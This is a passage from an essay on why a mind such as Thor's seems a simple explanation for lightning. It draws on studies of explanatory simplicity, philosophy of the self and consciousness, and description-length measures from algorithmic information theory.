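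The villager may have the same illusion about anger. However, Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for devices with visible parts, apparently because people mistake what they can see for what they know, and a mind has no visible parts. They also found that people judged their knowledge of film plots much more accurately than their knowledge of devices. "Someone insulted Thor, so he threw a thunderbolt" is more like a plot than a description of a lock, and the villager does know the plot. He would notice the gap in his understanding only if someone asked him how a mind turns an insult into a throw, which people seldom ask each other.

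Another of Keil's findings shows that ignorance does not always make things seem simple. He asked 25 adults and 77 children whether various subjects needed an expert. Adults thought there could be experts on dogs that are good at hunting, but not on dogs with red collars. Keil points out that many adults could not name anything that makes a good hunting dog, yet could still tell there was something to know. Fourth-graders judged the subjects almost as adults did. People could in principle sense hidden complexity in minds in the same way.

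In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) asked 317 people about 46 mental phenomena, from reaching for objects to falling in love. Separate groups of about 50 rated the phenomena on different scales. The more a phenomenon seemed to involve an experience that only its owner could know, the more complex people thought it was (a correlation of 0.48 across the items). This is the opposite of what one would expect if introspection made things seem simple. But the more conscious control people seemed to have over a phenomenon, the less complex it seemed (a correlation of −0.59). The second result fits Minsky's remark, since deliberate actions are easy for the person doing them. It may also reflect the choice of items, because some, like depression, were disorders, which people rated as both complex and hard to control.

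Many people agree that love is complex when asked directly. They may still use it as a simple explanation, much as a driver can say "the engine failed" without thinking about what is in an engine. The second premise explains why nothing in the experience of love or anger would stop them. The third premise concerns whether they actually judge such an explanation by what it adds to concepts they already have.

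### The self without parts

Some philosophers have made a stronger claim, that the conscious self has no parts. René Descartes argued in the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641) that every body is divisible, because one can always divide it in thought. But he could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing. If he lost a foot, his mind would lose nothing. He did not count willing, sensing and understanding as parts of the mind, because the same undivided mind does all three. He concluded that the mind must be distinct from the body.

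The first part of this describes well how things seem. When a man hears a bell and decides to answer the door, he does not feel that one thing hears and another decides. But failing to find parts does not show that there are none. A person looking at a smooth stone can't see its atoms either. Brain injuries also separate abilities that feel like the work of one thing. People who can no longer recognise faces can often still recognise the same people by their voices, so at least some of what the mind does depends on separate mechanisms.

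A better argument for a simple self starts from what a single thought requires. If each word of a verse occurred to a different person, none of them would have thought the whole verse. It seems to follow that all the parts of a thought must belong to one thing, and that this thing cannot itself be a collection, or the same problem would arise again. Immanuel Kant set out this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) and called it the "Achilles" of its kind, meaning the strongest, but he rejected it.

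Kant objected that many things acting together can produce a single effect. The motion of a body is one motion, although it consists of the motions of all the body's parts. The idea of a thought doesn't rule out that a thought arises in a similar way. The people in the verse example are not connected, so the example shows only that the parts have to be connected.

Kant also explained why the self seems simple. The word "I" goes with every thought but describes no features of the thinker. The idea of the self has no parts because it has almost no content, and Kant warned against mistaking a simple idea of a thing for knowledge that the thing is simple. This makes the second premise more precise. Introspection gives people a way to refer to themselves that, like a name, leaves out what they are made of, rather than showing them a simple object.

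### Why experience seems irreducible

Kant's diagnosis concerns the self, but single experiences also seem simple. The redness of a tomato or the pain of a burn does not seem to consist of anything else. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. In a 2018 paper, he set out the "meta-problem" of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. Many people say, for example, that someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what red looks like. Saying this is a behaviour, and science can presumably explain it by what happens in the brain, whether or not it can explain experience itself.

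One explanation that Chalmers discusses starts from colour vision. A tomato's surface reflects light in a complicated pattern of wavelengths, but a person just sees it as red, which is enough for picking ripe tomatoes. A brain also has to keep track of its own states, and it may do so in an equally simplified way, marking one state as pain and another as seeing red without recording the neurons involved. The owner of such a brain would find these states simple and unlike anything physical, and would probably say so.

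Opacity alone could not explain this. People have no idea how they recall a maiden name, but few think that recalling it is beyond physics. Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked people whether science could one day fully explain each of the 46 phenomena. Their answers were almost unrelated to how complex a phenomenon seemed (a correlation of −0.06). People were more doubtful when it seemed to involve a private experience, and this was the strongest correlation (−0.67). In a follow-up with 218 people, the best predictor was the belief that only the person concerned can truly know that the experience is happening. These correlations across a list of items do not prove that privacy causes the doubts, but they do suggest that people can think something lies beyond science without thinking it simple or complex.

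Philosophers disagree about what a solution to the meta-problem would imply. Illusionists, such as Keith Frankish, think it would dissolve the hard problem. If a brain would judge its states to be irreducible whether or not they were, the judgement is no evidence that they are, just as the villager's feeling of simplicity is no evidence for Thor. Chalmers takes the meta-problem seriously but does not accept this conclusion. He thinks people know they are conscious by having experiences, not by observing that they are inclined to say so. Nobody knows about Thor in a similar way. This reply is a good reason to believe that experience exists, but it gives much less support to any particular view of what experience is made of.

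### Whether people are natural dualists

Dualism is the view that minds are not physical. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Descartes' Baby* (2004) that people are dualists by nature, which would make it easy for them to imagine a mind with no machinery behind it. Babies have one way of thinking about objects, which move when something pushes them, and another about people, who act on goals. Bloom thinks that because these two ways of thinking are separate, children grow up regarding bodies and minds as two kinds of thing.

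One piece of evidence is a 2004 study by Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund, in which children watched a puppet show where an alligator ate a mouse. When asked about the dead mouse, the children were more likely to say that it still loved its mother than that it still needed to eat.

The cognitive scientist Iris Berent holds a similar view and tested one of its consequences. If dualism comes from the way people reason about minds, it should be weaker in people who find such reasoning difficult, as many autistic people do. In 2022, Berent and colleagues reported that autistic participants were more likely than others to think a copy of someone's body would have that person's psychological traits, and that, unlike the others, they did not tend to think that thoughts survive death.

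Michael Barlev and Andrew Shtulman replied to the general claim in 2021, arguing that people ordinarily think of a person as a mind in a body and learn about ghosts, souls and gods from their culture. Justin Barrett and Frank Keil found in 1996 that people who said God could be everywhere at once still remembered stories about God as if he had to finish one task before starting another. If a mind without a body were the natural idea, believers should not imagine God with a body's limits.

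A 2021 study in six societies by H. Clark Barrett and colleagues partly supports both sides. People were more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue after death than that bodily functions do, as Bloom would expect. But in every society, most answers were that neither continues. This makes it doubtful that people assume by default that minds outlive bodies, although they seem to find the mind easier to separate from the body than bodily functions such as digestion.

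The second premise does not require people to be dualists. Thor has a body in the stories, and the villager can find Thor's anger a simple explanation without any view on whether it could exist apart from his body. Dualism would matter more to the claim that a mind with no mechanism at all is easy or natural to suppose.

### Simple experiences and thinking minds

So far the impression of simplicity has looked like a by-product of ignorance. Many dualists and panpsychists think the impression is accurate, at least for experience. Panpsychists hold that a very basic form of experience is found throughout matter. On both views, experience can be fundamental in the way that physicists take electric charge to be. Physicists don't explain an electron's charge by describing the electron's parts, and a complete account of the world might likewise have to include experience without explaining it in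 terms of parts.

They can also argue that experience is a special case. Saul Kripke pointed out that heat can differ from how it feels, because it is the motion of molecules and would exist even if nobody felt it, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain. If an experience is exactly what it seems to be, it is harder to say that its simplicity is only apparent.

But people can overlook structure even in their own experiences. An untrained listener may hear a chord as a single sound, and after some lessons hear three notes in it. Perhaps the lessons changed the experience, or perhaps the listener had been hearing three notes all along without noticing. As long as the second is possible, the fact that an experience seems simple doesn't prove that it is. McGinn notes that materialists, who hold that a pain is a state of the brain, face the opposite puzzle of explaining how something so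 complex can feel so simple.

Introspection may never settle this dispute, which is only about experience. But explanations such as Thor's anger for thunder rest mostly on abilities that need not be conscious, like noticing an insult and aiming a thunderbolt. Even if the dualists are right that the feeling of anger is a basic ingredient of the world, those abilities would be no simpler.

As McGinn observes, panpsychists who think that a mind consists of billions of tiny mental elements, corresponding to neurons and their parts, must also think that it is vastly more complex than it seems. A dualist who believes in a soul without parts has more room to disagree, and can say that the soul just has the power to think. But two souls can know different languages, hold different grudges and make different plans, and someone who wants to predict what each will do has to know these differences, even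 if neither soul has parts. The same problem arises for theologians who say that God has no parts.

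## How people judge that an explanation is simple

The third premise is that people judge how simple an explanation is by how little it adds to the concepts they already have. Psychologists have mostly tested a different idea, that people judge simplicity by counting causes. In a typical experiment, they ask people to diagnose made-up diseases, so nobody can draw on medical knowledge.

### One disease or two

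Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctors on an alien planet. Their patient had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, two others each caused a different one, and nothing else caused either. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 per cent chose the single disease.

The students who chose the single disease may have been reasoning well about probability. If each disease independently affects one alien in 15, only one alien in 225 has any particular pair. To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, but in most versions the other two were much more common. In one version they affected 268 and 280 aliens, so about 100 would have both by chance, twice as many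 as had the single disease. Two thirds of the students who read this version still chose the single disease. Even when the pair was ten times as probable, 39 per cent chose the single disease.

Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less probable, so they did take the numbers into account. Lombrozo calculates that, as a group, they behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as probable as the pair, so the odds against it had to reach roughly four to one before half of them would reject it. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain this preference. Most students could work out the chance of two things happening together when given it as a separate problem, and those who could were hardly more likely to choose the pair.

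Participants did change their answers when Lombrozo did the arithmetic for them. In a version where having the pair of diseases was one and a half times as probable as having the single disease, 61 per cent chose the single disease. When Lombrozo added that about 73 aliens had both diseases in the pair, only 17 per cent did. Simplicity seems to matter most when people don't know how probable the explanations are, and the villager doesn't know how probable it is that a god threw the lightning.

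Choosing a simple explanation also affected what people remembered. In another experiment, 108 students watched slides showing which aliens had tested positive for each disease, then diagnosed Treda and estimated how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When the pair was twice as probable as the single disease, students who still chose the single disease estimated on average that it affected 19 per cent of the aliens, compared with 8 per cent among those who chose the pair. The two groups' estimates for the other diseases did not differ reliably.

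These students may have misremembered the frequencies first and chosen their diagnosis accordingly. Michael Pacer and Lombrozo later tested this by asking some people to recall the frequencies before making a diagnosis and others afterwards. When the evidence did not favour the simpler diagnosis, people who chose it misremembered more if they had made the diagnosis first, so the choice must have contributed to the error. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, a villager who has settled on Thor as the explanation may come to remember more storms that followed an insult to the gods than there were.

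### Counting only the unexplained causes

In Lombrozo's task, the answer with fewer causes also had fewer causes that nothing else explained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated the two counts. They told people that Treda's symptoms appear only in aliens with both Morad's disease and Tritchet's disease. An alien can develop these two independently, or can get both from a third, Hummel's disease. The two possible explanations look like this:

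```
  With Hummel's disease          Without Hummel's disease

        Hummel's
        /      \
  Morad's    Tritchet's          Morad's    Tritchet's
        \      /                       \      /
        symptoms                       symptoms

  All causes:          3         All causes:          2
  Unexplained causes:  1         Unexplained causes:  2
```

83 per cent chose the explanation on the left, which has more diseases but only one that nothing else explains. Someone who counts every cause should choose the one on the right. Other people chose between Tritchet's disease alone and a chain in which Hummel's disease causes Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. Both explanations have one unexplained cause, and people were about evenly divided, with 44 per cent choosing the chain despite its extra link.

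Only 36 people's answers counted in this experiment, because nearly half of those recruited failed questions that checked whether they understood the task. But the preference for fewer unexplained causes appeared again in an experiment with 291 people who also saw how often the diseases occurred together, and it remained when Pacer and Lombrozo excluded fewer people.

They suggest that the preference is useful because someone who knows the first cause in a system can predict everything that follows from it, and can change a lot by changing that one thing. If so, people should care more about an unexplained cause when it reliably produces its effects. In a further experiment, people chose the Hummel's explanation more often when Hummel's disease nearly always led to the other two, although the evidence favoured the rival explanation by the same amount throughout. This might also favour Thor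 as an explanation, since a god who can do whatever he decides is a more reliable cause than a storm cloud, which may pass over without striking anything.

All of these experiments measured which explanation people preferred, which is not quite the same as which one seemed simpler to them. Few people mentioned simplicity when asked to justify their choice. In the experiment with 291 people, 11 of those who judged the diseases in the diagram did, and 8 of them were defending the answer with two diseases. They seem to have meant that it had fewer causes in total, whereas most people preferred the answer with fewer unexplained causes. Eleven people are too few to show what "simple" means to most people.

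### Causes that an explanation rules out

An explanation can also require that some causes are absent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, tested whether people take this into account. They described a museum's old clocks, one of which runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction makes it skip hours. People then compared two explanations. One was that the clock had misplaced spring-plugs but no worn gears or winding malfunction. The other was that it had worn gears and a winding malfunction but no misplaced spring-plugs.

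When each fault occurs in 20 per cent of clocks, the explanation with one fault is four times as probable as the one with two. When each occurs in 80 per cent, the reverse is true:

- One fault present and two absent: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032
- Two faults present and one absent: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

When each fault is present with probability 0.8, a fault's absence is unusual, and the single-fault explanation requires two absences. Someone who ignored the absences would compare 0.8 for the single fault with 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, for the two faults, and choose the single fault.

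Many people seem to have done that. On average, they judged the single fault more likely even when faults were common, although both explanations specified which faults were absent. Among the 96 people whose answers Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify, 43 per cent favoured the single fault whether faults were rare or common, and only 14 per cent switched to two faults when they should have.

People did better when an extra cause would have changed the result. In one scenario, a factory had used exactly four ounces of oil. Either one machine had needed all four ounces, or two others had needed two each. If all three had needed oil, the total would have been eight. In scenarios like this, 34 per cent of people gave the correct pattern of answers, compared with 16 per cent when the extra causes would have made no difference. Even in these scenarios, more people ignored the absences than took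 them into account.

Someone who says that Thor, rather than the cloud, caused a lightning strike is also ruling out the cloud as a cause. Storm clouds normally carry enough charge to produce lightning, so it would be surprising if this one had not caused the strike. A person who considers only the causes that an explanation includes would not notice that ruling out the cloud makes the Thor explanation less probable.

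### When people prefer complex explanations

Other experiments have found that people like complexity. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues collected answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for things to be explained as if to a five-year-old. According to Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017), people preferred the more complex explanations, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a follow-up in which people read one possible mechanism, a different one, or both together, and preferred to have both.

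In the alien task, the students had to choose between one disease and a different pair of diseases, whereas Zemla's readers could keep the first mechanism and add a second, which gave them more information. The longer explanation can't be more probable than the shorter one, because it makes all the same claims and more, but it may well be more helpful to someone who wants to understand what happened.

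Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable before they saw the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it would fit the evidence well. They asked one group whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have one disease or two. On a scale from −5 for the simple answer to 5 for the complex one, the average was −2.2. They asked another group which elf was more likely to develop both of two symptoms, one with a single disease that could cause both or one with two diseases that could each cause one. This group's average was 1.4 on the same scale.

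In an earlier study by Samuel Johnson, Andy Jin and Frank Keil, people who chose curves to fit points on a graph similarly tended to pick more complex curves than statistical theory recommends. They also thought that complex curves passed closer to the points, even when simpler curves fitted equally well.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil's account predicts that people should care less about simplicity when causes only sometimes produce their effects, because it is then less clear how well each explanation fits. In an experiment with 66 people, the preference for one disease was strongest when diseases always caused their symptoms (an average of −3.8 on the same scale) and weaker when they did so only some of the time (between −2.5 and −3.0).

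Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, suggest another way to reconcile the findings. They propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If they are right, one god might seem a satisfying explanation for a flash of lightning but too simple for a long war.

People also rate explanations of scientific findings more highly when they contain irrelevant information from a more basic science, as Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor reported in 2016. For example, a remark about the brain could make an explanation of a psychological finding seem better even if the remark explained nothing. This suggests that people do not generally dislike mechanisms, and the preference may make Thor a less appealing explanation to people who respect physics.

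These results count against the claim that people always prefer simple explanations. They do not contradict the third premise, which concerns only what makes an explanation seem simple. Someone may find Thor a simpler explanation than the physics and still think the physics is the better one. But since people often find complex explanations more convincing, the results do limit how far the seeming simplicity of Thor can explain why people believed in him.

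### Ease and familiarity

People may prefer the explanation with one disease for reasons other than its number of causes. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the preference changed when people saw similar scenarios repeatedly, although the number of causes stayed the same, and suggests that people may prefer explanations that are easier to process. This suggestion is closer to the third premise, because an explanation that uses familiar concepts should be easier to follow.

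However, *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 people and concludes that people rely on simplicity more to get the right answer than to save effort. The two conclusions are compatible if people take the ease of an explanation as a sign that it is true.

The disease experiments cannot settle whether familiarity matters, because nearly everything in them was equally unfamiliar. Participants had never heard of Morad's disease or Tritchet's disease, and the instructions introduced all the diseases in the same way. Testing the third premise would require comparing a familiar cause with an unfamiliar one while keeping the number of causes the same. The experiments do show that people care about how many causes they must accept without explanation, which the premise leaves out.

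### An agent as one unexplained cause

Familiarity and counting could together make Thor seem a simple explanation. If the villager thinks that a free choice needs no further cause, Thor's decision to throw a thunderbolt is a single unexplained cause, and everything else in the story follows from it. Tracing the decision back to an insult only lengthens the chain, which people in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiment did not mind. The villager will not think to count the hidden processes in Thor's mind that turn the insult into a throw.

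A meteorologist might instead start from warm, damp air near the ground, colder air above it and something that pushes the warm air upwards. To the villager, these look like three separate things that happened to be true at once. The meteorologist's explanation would then have three unexplained causes, while the explanation that Thor did it would have one.

But the comparison depends on where each explanation stops. The meteorologist could trace some of these conditions back to the sun heating the ground, which would reduce the number of unexplained causes, much as Hummel's disease did for the other two. A long mechanism that starts from a single event would have no more unexplained causes than the Thor explanation. If people instead judge simplicity by the total number of causes, Thor has a clearer advantage, since every step of the mechanism would add a cause.

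Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that when one cause always produces certain others, people may merge them into a single cause with more internal structure, though they did not measure how complex each cause was internally. The villager may do something similar with Thor, whose perception, memory and anger all come under one name. This would explain how the villager can count a mind as one cause without denying that minds are complicated.

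Applying these results to Thor is an inference, because none of the experiments asked people to choose between an agent and a mechanism. The nearest evidence is from Johnson and colleagues, who found in an experiment with 390 people that the preference for one cause over two was weaker for social questions than for physical ones. When causes always produced their effects, the averages were −1.8 for social questions and −2.8 for physical ones on the scale from −5 to 5. People apparently expect social events to have many causes.

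This doesn't clearly count against the idea that minds make simple explanations, because the causes offered in the social questions were not agents who decide to bring something about. For example, people could attribute a volleyball team's good teamwork to "collective flourishing" or to a combination of mutual trust and precise leadership. Johnson and colleagues also mention other experiments in which people explained a person's behaviour and preferred explanations with fewer goals. "Thor was angry and wanted to strike" is more like those explanations, but the experiments compared one goal with several and did not include a mindless alternative.

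Researchers could test this directly by describing a light that comes on in an empty house and asking people whether a person or a timer is the simpler explanation. Each explanation would involve one unexplained cause. In a second version, the timer could have turned on the light only if two unrelated faults had also occurred. If people judged the person simpler only in the second version, that would suggest they were counting unexplained causes. If they judged the person simpler in both, the count could not be the whole reason, and the familiarity of agents would be a more likely one.

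## What a mind costs when simplicity is measured in bits

The villager who finds Thor simpler than the physics could still be right, however people judge simplicity. According to the fourth premise, the villager is wrong because a mind needs a long description in a language not fitted to humans. Whether that is true depends on how we count bits and how much the count changes with the language.

### Description length and starting odds

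Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure in the 1960s, which is why description length also goes by the name Kolmogorov complexity. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, define it for any programming language U whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s:

K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

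A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Useful programs can be very short even in a plain programming language. Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics* gives a 140-bit program that reads a message in which every bit appears twice and prints each bit once.

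Solomonoff used description length to assign each hypothesis a probability before any evidence. A hypothesis written as a program K bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits make the hypothesis 1,024 times less probable. To serve as probabilities, the weights must add up to no more than one. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, points out that they would exceed one if 0, 1 and 01 all counted as programs, since 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25. The usual remedy is to rule out any program that begins with another complete program. Solomonoff's full method then adds up the predictions of all the remaining programs, giving shorter ones more weight.

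All of this depends on the choice of U. But anyone can run a Python program in another language, LISP, by first writing a Python interpreter in LISP and putting it in front of the program. The LISP version is then longer only by the length of the interpreter, and the same trick works in the other direction. This gives the invariance theorem. For any two such languages U and V there is a number c such that, for every x,

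|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The number c depends on the two languages but not on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) therefore treats the choice of language as irrelevant for long enough strings, though it notes that c may be large. But a hypothesis about lightning has a fixed length, and c can exceed that length. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) says that c has a very large effect on short strings.

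Changing the language can even reverse which of two things is simpler. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to do this by copying an existing language but making one very short program stand for a long one. This works like Yudkowsky's "Fnord", except that the abbreviation is now part of the language, so the bits needed to explain it aren't counted.

In a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one language without being arbitrary. But he supposed that estimates from different "reasonable" languages would "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically the same in all of them. He did not define "reasonable", and the dispute about Thor depends on which languages count as reasonable.

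### "Thor was angry" in two languages

Two programming languages could be identical except that the second has a working human brain built in. A program in the second language can be an English sentence, which the brain interprets. "Thor was angry" has 14 characters, counting spaces, so at eight bits each it takes 112 bits.

In the plain language, the program must also include the brain. Nobody knows how many bits that takes, but the human genome gives a rough idea. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or some 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky supposes for the sake of argument that 7.5 megabytes of this, or perhaps 75, specify how an infant's brain wires itself. He puts the laws of physics at a few kilobytes. With 7.5 megabytes for the brain and three kilobytes for the physics, the lengths are roughly these:

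| Explanation | Plain language | Language with a brain built in |
|---|---|---|
| "Thor was angry" | 60,000,112 bits | 112 bits |
| The laws of physics | 24,000 bits | 24,000 bits |

The two Thor figures differ only by the number of bits needed to describe a brain. That number is also about the size of c for these two languages, since an interpreter for the second language, written in the first, would have to contain a brain. The invariance theorem holds, but it allows a discrepancy large enough to change which explanation is simpler. The physics explanation is shorter by almost 60 million bits in the first language, while the Thor explanation is shorter by almost 24,000 bits in the second.

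The figure for the brain could be far too high, because the genome is repetitive, much of it may do nothing, and a shorter program might build the same brain. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so any figure based on a known description is only an upper limit. The figure could also be too low. A genome builds a brain only inside a living cell, in a world that already has chemistry, and the resulting infant hasn't yet learned what an insult is. Yudkowsky estimates the hundred trillion synapses of an adult brain at about a petabyte, or eight million billion bits, though presumably few of those bits affect whether Thor gets angry.

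Thor need not have a human brain either. But even a nematode simulation, which Alexander put at a few hundred kilobytes, would take about a hundred times as many bits as the laws of physics, and a nematode is not capable of resentment. A mathematical definition of intelligence without emotions might be much shorter, though this matters more for God than for Thor.

The table also makes Thor look simpler than he would be, because it leaves out what he has to do. Lightning magnetises iron, splits trees and travels down metal rods, all as Maxwell's equations describe. A reader of *Occam's Razor* noted in a comment that a program for Thor would have to specify a mind that wants the world to behave like that. Thor would then need to know the equations, or something equivalent, which would add their length to his program.

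### The witch and the sequence

The total length of an explanation, in bits, is the length of the hypothesis plus the number of bits needed to pick out the actual data from everything the hypothesis allows. Picking out the data takes one bit if the hypothesis gives them a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if it gives them a probability of 1/1,024.

Suppose the data are 0101010101. The digits could come from a fair coin, from a rule that alternates 0 and 1, or from Heinlein's witch, who can produce any sequence she likes. The lengths of these explanations in the first column are made up, and they favor the witch by counting only the five letters of the word "witch".

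| Explanation | Own length | Total for 10 digits | Total for 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 10 bits | 20 bits | 1,010 bits |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 50 bits | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| A witch did it | 40 bits | 50 bits | 1,040 bits |

For ten digits, the coin is the best explanation, because stating a rule takes more bits than it saves. For a thousand digits, the rule gives a much shorter description than the coin. The witch explanation is always exactly 30 bits longer than the coin explanation, however long the sequence grows, because blaming a witch still requires listing every digit.

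Her accuser might try to improve the explanation by specifying a witch who likes the sequence 0101010101 in particular. Yudkowsky considers a similar move with a coin that has landed HTTHHT. If someone fixed the coin to give exactly that result, the result is 64 times more likely than it would be with a fair coin. But writing the result into the hypothesis takes six bits, which lowers the hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of 64 and cancels the gain.

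A commenter on the essay made a better attempt, suggesting that a witch would be more likely to produce a neat sequence like 01010101 than a messy one like 00011011. Yudkowsky replied that the message would then consist of an accusation of witchcraft, a program for the pattern and any remaining data, and that one might as well leave out the accusation. The commenter largely accepted this but added that the word "witch" would mean something if the witch had a definite personality. Assuming her would then shorten the description of some sequences and lengthen that of others. Assuming a mind justifies the extra bits when stating what it wants is the shortest way to state what will happen, as it often is with people.

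This argument doesn't depend on the choice of reference language, because even if "witch" took a single bit, naming her would not shorten the list of digits. But it applies only to an agent who might do anything. If Thor reliably struck the houses of people who had insulted him, naming him would shorten the record of strikes, and we would again need to know how many bits it takes to describe him.

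### A brain as the reference language

The language with a brain built in meets the formal requirements, though it may look like a cheat. Its programs are English instructions for an imaginary person who never tires or dies and has an endless notebook. The output is whatever the person writes down. Someone who can follow a computer program step by step can carry out any computation, so the person is a universal machine, and Solomonoff's definition gives no reason to prefer Python.

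There is some case for measuring simplicity in ordinary language. Another commenter on *Occam's Razor* argued that the Norse would have done badly if they had started to judge explanations by the length of computer programs. Their own language had short words for the things that mattered around them, such as people, animals and weather, so it carried useful information about what to expect. On this view, English is a perfectly good reference language, and the thunder god is a bad explanation because it fails when people investigate thunder.

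Starting weights are supposed to come before the evidence, but a brain is largely a result of evidence, built up through evolution and experience. The word "angry" is short because people have had to deal with angry people for a very long time. That history is a good reason to expect anger behind a slammed door, but it gives no information about what happens in clouds. Someone who uses the brain to measure simplicity in both cases is assuming that what holds for people also holds for clouds.

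Measuring simplicity in bits can also be circular, because what counts as simple depends on what the language's designer has made short to describe. If the language has a brain like the villager's built in, the measure will match his feeling that Thor is simple, whether or not that feeling is a guide to the truth.

Choosing the simplest language does not solve the problem, because comparing languages requires another language to measure them in, and it is possible to design one that gives itself the shortest description. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a more practical arrangement, in which everyone agrees on one minimal machine and each person records their background knowledge separately, including any preferred language. People can then write programs however they like, but the knowledge that makes those programs short stays visible. The villager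 can still say "Thor was angry" in 112 bits, as long as he also records that the sentence relies on a human brain to interpret it.

### Once people are known to exist

The villager can answer that he has not borrowed anything, because he already knows that brains exist from living among people who have them. Any full description of his world has to include angry people somewhere, so his explanation doesn't need to describe them again.

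Kolmogorov's theory has a way of expressing this. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as an input. If y is a long book and x is the same book with one word changed, K(x) is large but K(x|y) is tiny. For people and Thor together, apart from a few bits to join the two programs,

K(people and Thor) ≤ K(people) + K(Thor | people)

The 60 million bits for a brain are part of K(people). If the villager's theory and its rival both need those bits to account for the neighbours, the bits cancel out, and we only have to compare K(Thor | people) with K(physics | people).

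Yudkowsky raises this objection in his own dialogue. One character says that a god is a far bigger program than the physics of rainbows. The other replies that Abraham Lincoln had a hundred trillion synapses too, yet nobody looks for simple mechanical rules to explain what he did. A program that can already model people needs only a small addition to model one more. The first character concedes that he may have to "retreat from that example somewhat".

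The concession is right, and it applies to more than gods. A hunter who sees smoke beyond a hill can suspect a campfire even though human brains are complicated. His judgment should depend on how many people live nearby and how often they light fires. If complexity alone counted against human causes, we would have to doubt that people write letters.

But describing Thor takes more than describing a new neighbour. A neighbour has parents, a body that works like other bodies and some way of having reached the village, and the villager's knowledge of people supplies nearly all of this. Thor's description must add a home in the sky and some connection between his decisions and enormous electrical discharges. No known person has such a power, so the program cannot copy it from K(people). Thor's father and mother in the stories are gods too, so their descriptions need the same additions.

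Nobody has worked out how long these additions are. "Whatever he aims at gets struck" is a short sentence, and a villager who cares only about where the bolts land may need little more. If so, the difference in length between the Thor theory and the physics could be a few thousand bits in either direction, far less than 60 million. If the theory must also cover what lightning does to iron and trees, it has to include the physics too, and Thor only makes it longer.

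Experience also shortens mindless explanations. The villager knows rivers, falling stones and fires that spread by themselves. If he has ever seen sparks jump from a fur in dry weather, he can call lightning a very large spark, which is as short as calling Thor a very strong man. His familiarity with people therefore removes most of the extra length of the Thor explanation, but doesn't make it shorter than the mindless one.

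### Minds that arise from short laws

A physicist may not need extra bits to describe people. If the laws of physics produced people, through the formation of planets and the evolution of life, then a program for those laws already accounts for them, even though no line of it describes a mind.

The output of a program only a few kilobytes long can contain something that takes millions of bits to describe, because a part can be far more complex than the whole. Yudkowsky's example is a library of all possible books, which a very short program can print. A program that prints one particular book has to specify which one, and that usually takes about as many bits as the book itself. In the same way, the Earth takes many more bits to describe than the laws that formed it, because the description has to specify where and when to look.

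A brain could also be described by giving the laws of physics and then an address where a brain is located. Evolution makes brains much more common than they would be by chance, so the address might be much shorter than a list of the brain's connections. The figure of 60 million bits could then be far too high. Even so, a program that described Thor's mind this way would contain the laws of physics plus an address, so it would still be longer than the laws alone.

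How much a mind adds to a theory's complexity therefore depends on whether the theory produces the mind or assumes it at the start. Program length does not depend on how many things the program produces, so a universe with ten billion minds can be as simple as an empty one. Yudkowsky compares this with an old objection that if certain hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, there would be far too many stars. The galaxies added stars but no new kind of law. A mind that is a fundamental part of the world, however, has to be written into the program in full because nothing else in the program produces it.

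The result depends on measuring a program's length and ignoring how long it runs. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time. This adds little for an ordinary computation, but as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics. Simulating a quantum computer with a million components could take around 2^1,000,000 steps, which would add a million bits. At that rate, a quantum system of 60 million components would add as many bits as the table gives for Thor's brain, and the universe is much bigger than that.

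Yudkowsky rejects Levin's measure for this reason, since it would make quantum mechanics almost impossible to believe before anyone had seen the evidence. That seems fair, but his argument relies on already knowing about quantum mechanics, so it couldn't have helped someone choosing a measure of simplicity before knowing any physics.

### Whether any of this is objective

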